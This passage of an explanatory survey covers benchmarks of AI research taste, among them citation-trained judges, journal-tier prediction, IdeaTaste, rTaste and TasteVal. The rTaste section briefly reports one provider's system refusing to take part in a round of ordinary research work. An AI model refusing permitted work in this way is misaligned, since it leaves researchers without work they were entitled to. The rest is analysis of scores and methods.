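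High author alignment is therefore weak evidence of judgement. Gemini 3 Pro may be better than Llama 4 Maverick at judging what a project needs, or it may be better at recognising which suggestion comes from the paper. Even a score of 90% wouldn't show which explanation is right, since a model could be better than embeddings at matching a suggestion to its source.

Some evidence suggests that the models did not simply follow similarity. A model that did would stably choose the alternative on all 16 pairs where the alternative was closer, and on none of the other 64. Across the eight models, the rates were 30% and 25%, respectively, so closeness made little difference to how often they rejected the authors' suggestion. The models probably used something else in the text, but these figures can't show whether it was the worth of the project or a subtler clue to the source.

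The scores would be easier to interpret if the authors' suggestion were closer to the context in exactly half the pairs, because the similarity rule would then score 50%. The present set could supply only 32 pairs balanced in this way, 16 of each kind. With so few pairs, guesses that stayed the same in both orders could score anywhere from about 33% to 67%.

### Disagreeing with the authors

Trehan and Chopra don't treat stable divergence as a mistake, because the alternative is a real suggestion from another research group and may be the better idea. For example, two models gave different but defensible answers about a paper that described a more efficient way to adapt a language model to new tasks. Its authors suggested building the method into existing software. GPT-5.2 Pro described this as mostly engineering and chose the alternative, which was to test how widely the method worked. Gemini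 3 Pro chose the authors' suggestion because using the method would show its practical value.

The models often rejected the same suggestions. On 24 pairs, at least four of the eight models stably chose the alternative over the suggestion, compared with about 11 pairs expected if their choices had been independent. Those alternatives may have been better, or the models may share a habit, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

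Trehan and Chopra tested whether the models were knowingly disagreeing with the authors by asking seven of the models to predict the authors' choices in the stable divergences. A model that understood the authors' preference but didn't share it should have switched to the authors' choice. The models switched in only 11 of 157 cases, and in 114 they still picked the alternative in both orders. Most of these divergences therefore look more like failures to predict the authors' choices than like independent taste.

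People did not match the authors especially well either. In a pilot, ten participants with a median of three years' experience in machine learning answered questions about 23 of the pairs, seeing each in only one order. They declined to choose 13 times and picked the authors' suggestion in 58 of the other 95 answers (61%). The closest comparison is with the table's last column, where the models range from 55% to 76%, but it is rough because the models answered all 80 pairs.

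On one pair, all five participants who made a choice rejected the authors' suggestion. They may have been right, because authors can list future work that they don't consider a priority. They might include an idea because a reviewer asked for it, or because they don't intend to pursue it themselves and hope somebody else will. The projects the authors took up next would be a better guide to what they thought worth doing, although those choices would also reflect their budgets.

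## Citations and later papers: predicting what a field will value

A research team's next project shows what that team thought was worth doing. The choices of a whole field provide a much larger reference standard. They include which papers other researchers cited, which journals accepted them, and which ideas people went on to publish. Researchers leave this record as they work, so nobody has to recruit raters. TASTE's 92 pairs required ratings and discussions by ten researchers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained 720,341 pairs from citation counts.

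Researchers can also ask a model what a field should do next and compare its answer with the following year's papers, which the model can't have seen. But this standard measures what a field came to value, which may not be what was most worth doing. It covers only published work, so it also misses good ideas that nobody tried.

### Training a judge on citations

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the citations it can be expected to collect over all future years:

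impact = E[citations in year 1] + E[citations in year 2] + …

Nobody can observe this sum, so the researchers use the citations that papers have received so far. Raw counts would favour older papers and larger fields, so they paired papers from the same field and year, drawing on 2.1 million papers published through 2024. They kept only pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations. The model receives both titles and abstracts and has to pick the paper with more citations.

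Their judge learns by trial and error. It writes several answers to the same pair, each with its reasoning, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, weighting each answer by its distance from the average in standard deviations. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, they all match the average, so comparing them has no effect on training.

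The table shows how often models picked the more cited paper before and after this training. A model has to choose the same paper when the two swap places, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Papers through 2024, before | After | Papers from 2025, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3% | 61.9% | 23.3% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 46.3% | 57.9% | 45.5% | 58.7% |
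| Qwen3-4B | 58.1% | 77.3% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7% | 82.7% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4, no special training | 81.6% | – | – | – |

Qwen2.5-1.5B's 5.3% is far below what a coin flip would score, so it must have been choosing mostly by position. Much of its large improvement therefore comes from learning to ignore the order. The Qwen3 models' gains are more impressive, and they held up on papers from 2025, which the training pairs didn't cover. Tong and colleagues report that the judgement also carried over to fields left out of training and to measures of community interest other than citations.

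The best trained judge and GPT-5.4 score about one point apart. With 1,000 test pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the gap is too small to show which is better. GPT-5.4, a large general model, had apparently learned most of what the smaller judge learned from citations.

Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train a second model, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. The second model writes several ideas, the judge compares each idea with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four ideas, one that beats two of the other three gets a reward of 2/3. One of their example papers is about whether a popular way of training models to reason can take them beyond what they could already do. For this paper, the trained model proposed a bonus for attempts that differ from a model's usual solutions but still look promising.

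After training, the second model's ideas usually beat those of the untrained version. But nobody has carried out these ideas, so they have no citations, and their "higher potential impact" is only a prediction. A model trained against a judge also learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. If the judge prefers abstracts that promise a general framework, for example, the second model will write more abstracts of that kind.

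### Judging an idea without its results

An abstract usually includes the work's results, so a judge that reads "our method halves the error" is partly evaluating a result, whereas someone choosing a project has only the idea.

In one small test, models had to predict citations without seeing the papers' results. The test used 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, ranked by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. A model reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results, and other models compared the ideas in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly, even when the prompt told them that only citations mattered. Longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results, the correlation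 with the true ranking rose to about 0.53. A test of 38 papers on a single subject can't show that the task is impossible, but it suggests that models' success in citation tests depends partly on seeing the results in abstracts.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, also removed the results, but used journal tiers instead of citations. They turned articles from eight fields, including psychology, economics and management, into short pitches containing only the research question and its theoretical framing. The model had to predict which of four journal tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", had published the article. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned small models to produce the right label, using a few thousand pitches per field.

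In management, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, each of whom rated eight pitches.

| Judge of management pitches | Right tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 frontier reasoning models | 31.1% |
| Majority vote of the experts, ties left out | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning | 59.2% |

With 120 pitches, guessing would usually score between 17% and 33%, so the frontier models of early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were barely distinguishable from guessing. They put too many pitches in the favourable and middle tiers. In May, Gong and colleagues added GPT-5.5 and found that extended reasoning did not improve scores in any of the eight fields. Fine-tuned models did much better in every field, with best scores of 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology.

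A small model beat journal editors at their own job, and the editors hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the human panels scored between 0.03 and 0.05. Gong and colleagues argue that individual reviewers are noisy but that a field's thousands of decisions together contain a consistent standard that no single editor could write down. A model trained on those decisions can learn that standard.

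The models could instead have learned which subjects each tier's journals publish. Each pitch takes its tier from the journal that published the article, and the management pitches came from only 19 journals. Suppose one of these journals specialises in family firms and is in the third tier. A model could learn to answer "third tier" whenever a pitch mentions a family firm, and it would often be right without judging the pitch. Gong and colleagues reply that three different models all improved and did well or badly in mostly the same fields, which suggests the signal is in the data. But the link between subjects and journals is also in the data, and all three models could have learned it. Testing models on pitches about the same subject from different tiers would distinguish the two explanations.

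In their own transfer test, they tried management-trained models on the other seven fields. The larger models performed better there, although the small ones had done just as well within management. This hints that the small models may have relied more on cues specific to management journals.

### IdeaTaste and the papers of 2026

Picking the better of two published papers is still easier than thinking of one. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models write proposals and compared them with what researchers went on to publish. They froze the literature of four research areas at the end of 2025:

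- machine learning systems, which is about running and training models efficiently;
- code generation;
- world models, which predict how an environment will change when somebody acts in it;
- automated research.

Each agent could search 30,264 to 94,674 older papers, depending on the area, and had 20 steps to write one proposal. The reference standard was the area's 1,136 to 5,188 papers from January to August 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in all. Some agents received only a written definition of their area. Others also received a topic, a map of the most common tasks and methods, or a topic plus access to earlier agents' proposals.

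The first score, citation matching, measures how far agents build on the same literature as researchers. It uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If a human paper cites A, B, C and D, and a proposal cites C, D, E and F, they share two of six distinct papers, so their similarity is 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33.

Zhong and colleagues find the closest human paper for each proposal and the closest proposal for each human paper, average each set of similarities, and take the harmonic mean of the two averages, as in F1. Both averages matter because the proposals could all match one human paper and miss the rest. Suppose ten human papers have no references in common, and every agent copies the reference list of the first. Every proposal has a perfect match, giving an average of 1, but only one human paper in ten does, giving 0.1.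 The combined score is 2 × 1 × 0.1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.18.

For idea matching, a language model summarises every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. An AI judge then decides, heading by heading, whether a human paper agrees with any of the five most similar proposals. Rare agreements count for more. If a fraction *p* of the human papers find a match among the other human papers under some heading, that heading has the weight

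weight = −log₂ *p*

In machine learning systems, 28% of papers share a problem with another 2026 paper, but only 4% share an approach. Because matching approaches are rarer, each one scores 4.6, compared with 1.8 for a matching problem.

Even the human papers didn't match one another closely. They scored 16% to 21% on citations and 11% to 14% on ideas, depending on the area, and Zhong and colleagues treat these scores as the human level. The agents averaged about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas, and no group of agents reached half of it on either.

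This comparison somewhat disadvantages the agents. A researcher who published in August 2026 had seven months of newer work to respond to, as well as talks and conversations, while the agents had nothing after December 2025. Each human paper also had thousands of others it could match, compared with 300 proposals in a normal group of agents. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of this difference in numbers by having two models write as many proposals as there were human papers, up to 17 times the usual number. The scores rose a little and then levelled off far below the human level.

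### Right direction, wrong problem

Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find a community's directions but miss the concrete approaches. They support the first claim by labelling the tasks and methods in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals on automated research. Agents given a topic and access to earlier proposals covered nearly all the tasks and methods that researchers worked on, weighted by how common they were, and about half the task-method combinations. They covered about twice as many combinations as agents given only the definition of the area, but their score for matching ideas was only slightly higher, at 1.83% against 1.67%.

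The separate scores for each heading suggest that the agents go wrong before they get to the approach. The table shows the share of 2026 papers in machine learning systems that had a match when each agent had a topic.

| Heading | Among other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
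| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched one-fortieth as many approaches as the human papers did, and one-sixteenth as many problems. Because a shared label such as "expert caching" is much broader than a shared problem, the model could find the broad direction and still rarely choose the particular problem researchers had chosen, which is the choice that problem evaluation is about.

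An agent's proposal can also be reasonable when it misses the approach a later paper took. Some large models consist of many "experts" and use only a few of them for any one word, but fetching the right ones from slow memory takes time. One 2026 paper describes retraining the part of the model that picks experts so that it reuses recent ones. An agent proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting from the prompt which experts to fetch early. Both approaches address the same problem, and an engineer might sensibly want to try both.

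### Were the unmatched proposals any good?

A proposal that matches no human paper could be a bad idea or a good one that researchers overlooked. To find out which was more common, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told their source. Half of the proposals matched a paper, and half of the papers matched a proposal. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

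| Documents | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a matching proposal | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| Proposals with a matching paper | 39.2 | 54.2 |
| Papers without a match | 49.0 | 72.4 |
| Proposals without a match | 37.9 | 46.6 |

Reviewers thought the unmatched proposals least likely to succeed, and Zhong and colleagues take this to mean that they are weaker directions rather than neglected opportunities. The gap between proposals and papers is hard to interpret. Reviewers saw each document's abstract, and a finished paper's abstract normally reports that the method worked. They also guessed that 86% of the proposals came from a machine, compared with 39% of the papers, so any prejudice against AI could have widened the gap.

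Comparing matched with unmatched proposals avoids both problems. The two groups differ by only 1.3 points in overall rating and 7.6 in expected success, where one step on the reviewers' five-step scale is 25 points. If single ratings typically vary by about one step, the difference between two groups of 96 ratings has a standard error of 25 × √(2/96) ≈ 3.6 points. The gap in expected success is then about two standard errors, which is suggestive but weak evidence.

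Comparing the six models casts more doubt on matching as a sign of taste. The table shows the reviewers' overall ratings next to each model's idea score, averaged over the four areas for agents that had a topic and could read earlier proposals.

| Model | Idea matching | Reviewers' overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 |
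| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 |

The order is almost exactly reversed. The model that matched the most human ideas wrote the worst proposals, and the one that matched the fewest wrote the best, with a score close to the human papers' 49.5. Reviewers rated only 16 proposals per model, all from the other three set-ups, so the exact ranking means little, but the overall pattern is too strong to ignore. Vagueness may explain it, because "Serving large models costs too much" matches the motivation of many papers, while a precise account of one bottleneck matches few, and the AI judge was told to overlook differences in the level of detail. IdeaTaste shows convincingly that agents don't do what researchers do next, but it gives much weaker evidence about which model has better taste.

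### Many agents, one favourite

IdeaTaste also measured how much the proposals in a group repeated one another. Among human papers on machine learning systems, about 15% of an idea's weighted content also appeared in a similar paper. Among proposals by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents with no assigned topic, the figure was 83%. Assigning topics and showing agents earlier proposals reduced it to 47%. Proposals by other models overlapped less, but every group of agents produced more repetition than the human researchers did.

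Repetition matters because the worth of a project depends on who else is working on it. Suppose project A is worth 10, project B is worth 7, and a second team adds nothing by repeating the first team's work. Two agents with perfect judgement will both choose A, for a total of 10. If one had chosen B, the total would have been 17. Tests such as TASTE, which score one choice at a time, can't detect this duplication, and it would get worse if everybody consulted the same excellent judge.

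*Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports that when 120 frontier agents each chose an AI safety project, their choices were as crowded as an even split over about 60 projects. If 120 agents chose independently from 60 equally likely projects, about 119 of the 7,140 possible pairs of agents would choose the same project.

Fantl describes a weighted lottery as the remedy. An agent divides the field into 5 to 10 options, weights each by how much promising work it contains, and draws one with a random number generator. It repeats this within the chosen option until it reaches a single project. Agents that did this spread out as though over about 890 projects, which would leave only about eight clashing pairs. Listing the options and then picking the favourite didn't clearly help, so the improvement came from the draw itself.

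The draw will sometimes send an agent to a project that it considers second-rate, and Fantl reports that the team could not measure the resulting loss. In the example above, sending a team to B is worthwhile as long as B has any value, but only because a second team on A adds nothing. In real research, a second attempt may catch an error in the first. The lottery also relies on the agents' weights, whether those weights reflect good or bad judgement.

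Fantl's group later published the method as a letter to AI agents, and tested about 50 versions on about 5,300 agents. Changing only the title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that ran the lottery from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. It is a little worrying that a web page's title can so strongly affect how an agent decides what to work on.

### Prestige, fashion and hindsight

Researchers cite papers they have heard of, and they hear more about papers from famous laboratories. Gong and colleagues object to Tong and colleagues' method on these grounds, arguing that a journal's prestige and an author's connections distort citations, which also take years to accumulate. Tong and colleagues' judge doesn't see authors' names, but a paper's subject or style can reveal the laboratory. Comparing papers by the same author or from the same institution removes much of the famous laboratories' advantage,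 and Tong and colleagues report that their judge's gains persisted under controlled comparisons.

They also defend using citations as the standard. Following the philosopher David Hume, they argue that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and they see citations as science's version of that verdict. The analogy is imperfect because a citation is not always praise. Researchers also cite software they used, datasets they tested on and papers they think are wrong.

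Gong and colleagues prefer journal tiers because they record a decision made before any citations existed. But tiers rank journals by prestige, so a model trained on them learns prestige directly. Gong and colleagues accept that a tier is a stand-in for a field's evaluation, not a measure of true quality.

A second objection is that any score that rewards agreement with a field penalizes good ideas that are out of fashion. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a recent computer science preprint, which suggests that big breakthroughs in AI draw so much attention to the winning approach that the range of other ideas shrinks. A judge trained on that record would steer researchers further toward the winning approach.

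Zhong and colleagues reply that they use "research taste" descriptively. Their scores measure whether agents anticipate a community's choices, and the team says that a low score does not by itself mean low quality. This is a fair defence of the measurement, but it fits poorly with their conclusion that low matching reflects "a deficit in research taste". That conclusion depends on the reviewers' modest preference for matched proposals. They add that even a weak paper counts, because its authors judged the problem worth pursuing. By 2026 some of those authors had help from AI. As that help grows, agents could match the record of published papers better simply because other agents had shaped it.

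A field's average also hides its members' disagreements. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven researchers in quantum algorithms compare proposals, and the researchers sometimes held opposite preferences about the same pair. One researcher may favour a new concept where another wants something widely applicable. Fan and colleagues therefore start from the field's record and then adjust to each researcher with 15 comparisons. When they tried this in a working system, people were more likely to inspect, refine or pursue the proposals it ranked highly. For a model that advises one person, that person's preferences may be a better target than the whole field's citations.

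The last difficulty is that a model's training data may contain information about how things turned out, even without contamination in the usual sense. If a certain 2024 paper is removed from the training data of a 2026 model, the remaining data may still show which subjects became popular in 2025, and that is often enough to guess which of two papers did well. Tong and colleagues' test on 2025 papers shows that their training carries over to a later year, but not that the underlying models had no information about that year.

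Gong and colleagues used only articles published after June 2025 but concede that they can't verify what the frontier models were trained on. Since those models scored close to chance, any exposure to the articles didn't help them much. Zhong and colleagues included two models trained before 2026, whose training data can't have contained any of the papers the models had to anticipate. These two models reached about 26% of the human level on ideas, compared with 14% for the four newer models. Exposure to the answers therefore can't explain the scores, although one of the two older models is Llama 4 Scout, whose success at matching is probably weak evidence of its judgement. Zhong and colleagues plan to keep moving the cutoff forward, so that each new model writes its proposals before the field publishes its papers.

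## Choices of experiments checked by running them

Researchers can check a choice between experiments by running them and looking at the results, so they don't have to rely only on the field's opinion. This is slow and expensive, but the results can overturn what experts thought of an idea before it was tested.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 natural language processing researchers to write one research idea each. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. All the ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models, so that one person could test them in a few months without much hardware. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers then scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

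The reviewers gave the agent's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. They also found the agent's ideas more exciting (5.19 against 4.55), though the overall scores were close (4.85 and 4.68).

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the people. They had ten days to produce one idea, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The agent wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, about 200 of them distinct, and submitted the winners of a tournament of pairwise comparisons. The reviewers' opinions were also noisy. When the researchers split the reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed only 56% of the time about which ideas belonged near the top or the bottom, compared with 50% for guessing.

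### What happened when people tried the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the agent's ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher received a random idea on a topic of their choice, without being told its source, and spent about 100 hours on it before writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Then 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

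| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the agent's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures, which eliminated the agent's lead. The agent's ideas finished slightly behind, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

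The main reason seems to be that reviewers of an untested idea have to guess how it will turn out, and they often assume it will work. One reviewer said that whether an idea would make a solid paper was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Suppose an idea would deserve an 8 if it worked and a 2 if it failed, and has a 25% chance of working. Its expected score is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5, but a reviewer who assumes success will give it an 8. After the experiments, reviewers could also see missing comparisons with older methods, high running costs and gains too small to matter.

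Changes to the plans explain little of the fall. The researchers made about three changes per idea in both sets. Six of the agent's ideas had called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to rate the outputs, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the agent's ideas still fell significantly further. The researchers spent less time on the agent's ideas, an average of 94 hours against 113, but the reviewers found both sets equally faithful to the original plans.

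The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so it is poor evidence of how good a current model's ideas are. Its finding about the reviewers is probably less dated. Their scores for an untested idea mostly correlated only weakly with the scores it received after someone had tried it, and for the agent's ideas, the excitement scores correlated negatively. A model could match expert opinion of untested proposals, which is the standard in TASTE and in IdeaTaste's expert review, and still recommend experiments that disappoint.

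### Running every experiment, including the rejected ones

In ordinary research, nobody learns what the rejected experiments would have shown, so it's hard to tell whether the researchers chose well. Kanke avoided this problem in rTaste (October 2026) by running every experiment the agents proposed.

Six models each received seven papers in natural language processing, with their code. The papers had come out in August and September 2026, so there was little follow-up work for a model to find and repeat. Each model worked on each paper once as a single agent and once as a team, in which two copies drafted experiments, a third criticised them and a fourth chose the final versions. In each of these 84 rounds, the model had to propose five small experiments that would show whether a larger study was worthwhile. One provider's system refused to take part in one round, which left 83 rounds and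 415 experiments.

For each experiment, the agent wrote down a hypothesis and a threshold the result had to pass. It then gave the probability that the result would pass and ranked its five experiments by how worth pursuing they were. A separate model tried to run each experiment on one graphics processor in at most 45 minutes, and 412 experiments produced a result.

AI judges then assessed the experiments. An experiment counted as sound if it followed its plan and produced valid evidence, as valuable if it scored at least 2 out of 3 for research value, and as new if neither of two judges found close earlier work. Of the 415 experiments, 194 (47%) met all three conditions. About three in five experiments from the four larger models did so, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. Teams did slightly better than single agents, but the difference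 could be due to chance, and teams cost more than 1.5 times as much.

It is easy to propose a new experiment on a paper that is only weeks old. The models had also listed the follow-ups that came to mind from reading only the paper, and 44% of the experiments matched something on those lists. On one paper, all eight rounds by the larger models began with the same check of the same argument. Only 73 of the 194 good experiments went beyond testing the paper's own claims and rested on an idea that few researchers would have listed. Those 73 are 18% of everything the agents proposed. The agents are already useful for testing a new paper cheaply, but they seldom propose a good experiment that few others would have thought of.

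### Does the agent know which experiment is best?

After the experiments had run, three AI auditors ranked each set of five by research value. The agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite in about 32 of 83 rounds (38%), compared with about 17 (20%) expected from random picks, so the agents' rankings contain some information.

However, always picking the experiment that the agent had written down first, regardless of how the agent ranked it, would have worked almost as well. The agent's top-ranked experiment did better by only 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15), or two or three rounds.

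Kanke found that the agents tended to write down the obvious ideas first. The first experiment matched one of the lists of obvious follow-ups in 61% of rounds, and the fifth did in only 35%. The agents then mostly ranked the experiments in the order they had written them, which was also the order the prompt showed them in. Their first choices were no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new, which suggests that they weren't simply thinking of their best idea first.

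Agents and auditors may have agreed partly because both favoured safe experiments. The agent's first-choice experiment passed its threshold in 47% of rounds, and its last choice passed in 29%. The auditors, who had seen the results, also ranked sound experiments higher when they had passed, mostly because the experiments that passed gave clearer evidence. An agent could therefore match the auditors fairly often by choosing experiments that seemed likely to work, without considering how much anyone would learn from them.

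The agents also had little reason to rank carefully, since they knew all five experiments would run. Kanke suggests giving an agent a fixed budget to divide among its own experiments, so that a bad choice leaves less for the others, and giving human researchers the same budget for comparison.

### How the threshold changes the forecast

Whether an experiment counts as a success depends heavily on how the agent wrote the threshold for success. Suppose a method raises accuracy by 6 points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 10. The result passes if the agent predicted a gain of more than 5 points, but fails if it predicted that the whole interval would be above 5.

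GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually applied the threshold to the end of an interval, which is stricter than applying it to the measured value. The other models rarely did. Among the sound experiments, 45% of the results passed when the threshold applied to the measured value, but only 22% when it applied to the end of an interval. Kanke describes four rounds that tested the same hypothesis, that a model's own errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. The AI reviewers thought all four results supported it, but only three rounds passed. Those three had set the threshold at 5 points, and the fourth had set it at 8.

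An experiment that fails to meet its threshold can still give a clear answer. The reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that failed, and inconclusive in a fifth of those that passed.

Thresholds also affect forecasting scores. Kanke used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A forecast of 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the result passes and 0.7² = 0.49 if it fails, so lower is better. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.120 on its own experiments and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.222, which makes GPT-6 Astra look like a much better forecaster.

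But only 20% of GPT-6 Astra's results passed, compared with 55% of Fable 5.1's. A forecaster who always gave these rates would score 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on GPT-6 Astra's experiments and 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25 on Fable 5.1's, without judging any individual experiment. Most of the gap between the two models therefore comes from GPT-6 Astra's strict thresholds.

The agents' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192, where lower is better. Giving every experiment the pass rate on the other six papers scored 0.240, so the models can predict results to some extent. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five plans, did about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments. Averaging the forecasts of all six models gave 0.179. The easiest way to get a good Brier score is to propose experiments with predictable results, which are hardly worth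 running, so a good score is not a sign of good experiments.

### Models judging models

No person assessed any of the 415 experiments, so rTaste has no human baseline, and all its quality figures depend on AI judges, which have known biases. Two of the three auditors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also proposed some of the experiments and ran all of them.

Kanke tested the auditors by having another model insert a known fault into copies of ten experiments. A majority of the auditors caught eight of the ten faults and raised no false alarms about the originals. The auditors agreed moderately well about research value, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed barely more often than chance on whether an experiment had followed its plan.

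Of the two models that judged novelty, Opus 5.5 found close earlier work for 28 of the 415 experiments and GPT-6.1 Sol for 117, so a different pair of judges could have changed the count of 194 considerably. The auditors also tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher, so an agent that was good at choosing unusual experiments might have scored worse.

### Research taste as saved computing power

TasteVal, also from October 2026, has eight tasks, each with a numerical score, so it needs no judge of research value. Sherburn gives the model a fixed problem in AI research, such as choosing training data for a small language model, and 40 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. The model designs an experiment and describes it in words. A separate coding agent then writes and runs the code. This agent is the same for every model, so a model gains no direct advantage from being good at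 coding. The agent reports the results, and the model decides what to try next.

The team also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent and had the same budget. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

Sherburn defines a model's taste in experiments by the computing time it saves. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach their best score and the model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. When the model finishes behind the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the expert had reached that score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. The team combines tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 and 0.25 on two tasks average √(4 × 0.25) = 1. The team measures the newest models' savings against Claude Opus 5.0, which is closer to their level, then converts the result into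 expert units.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Fable 5.1 followed with 1.72 and GPT-6 Astra with 1.60, but both their intervals include 1. The intervals are wide because results on single tasks often differed by a factor of ten or more, so another eight tasks could have given quite different multipliers.

Opus 5.5 did better than strong human researchers, and the comparison did not favour the model. The human baseline was the best of two or more attempts, while the model's figure is an average of six runs per task. The experts could not use AI to design experiments, but most of them would not have had that help a few years ago either. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

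### Three months or fourteen

Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how long a model took to reach them. By that measure, the doubling time is 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

The two figures are compatible because progress slows down during a run. Suppose an expert reaches 91% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours for the rest. A model that scores 10% higher than the expert at every point, including the end, will reach the expert's final score after 20 hours (0.91 × 1.1 ≈ 1.00). That is half the time the expert needed, so the model's multiplier is 2.

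The results show the same pattern. Between GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the final score rose from 0.70 to 1.14 times the expert's. The multiplier matters more to a laboratory short of computing time, which gains a great deal from reaching the same result in half the hours. The final score, which has risen more slowly, is the more relevant measure for anyone who wants a much better result than people can achieve.

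### A fixed problem

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, although Sherburn counts it as part of research taste. The paper lists this among the reasons its results may overstate progress, since "picking problems worth solving" could be improving more slowly. Kanke classes TasteVal as a benchmark in which "the problem is given to the agent", whereas the agents in rTaste choose what to test.

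*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* (2025), a post about a test called TastyBench, calls the two abilities strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on it. TasteVal gives the model a problem and, after each experiment, a score that shows its progress so far.

The winning solutions support the view that TasteVal mostly rewards optimisation. Sherburn's team had a model sort 540 of the models' solutions into four groups: those that adjusted a known method's settings, combined known methods, altered a known method, or invented something new. The model put none of them in the last group, nor any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The team concludes that the gains came from "shallow and moderate optimization". The human experts did not invent anything either, and 92% of their solutions only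 tuned or combined known methods. The tasks may not require invention, in which case TasteVal doesn't measure whether models are capable of it.

The objection has limits. Every experiment uses part of the 40 hours, so the model must decide whether it is worth running before seeing the result. This is problem evaluation on a small scale, and models now do it well. But they can soon check their decisions against the score, and there is no such score for choosing a field or a research question.

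Sherburn's team hid the scoring method and the validation scores on four of the tasks to find out how much models depend on this feedback. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Four tasks are too few to rule out luck, and the experts whose results served as the baseline could see their scores. Still, a drop of about half suggests that a clear score contributes a lot to the models' performance. In most research, people have to work out for themselves how to tell whether they are making progress.

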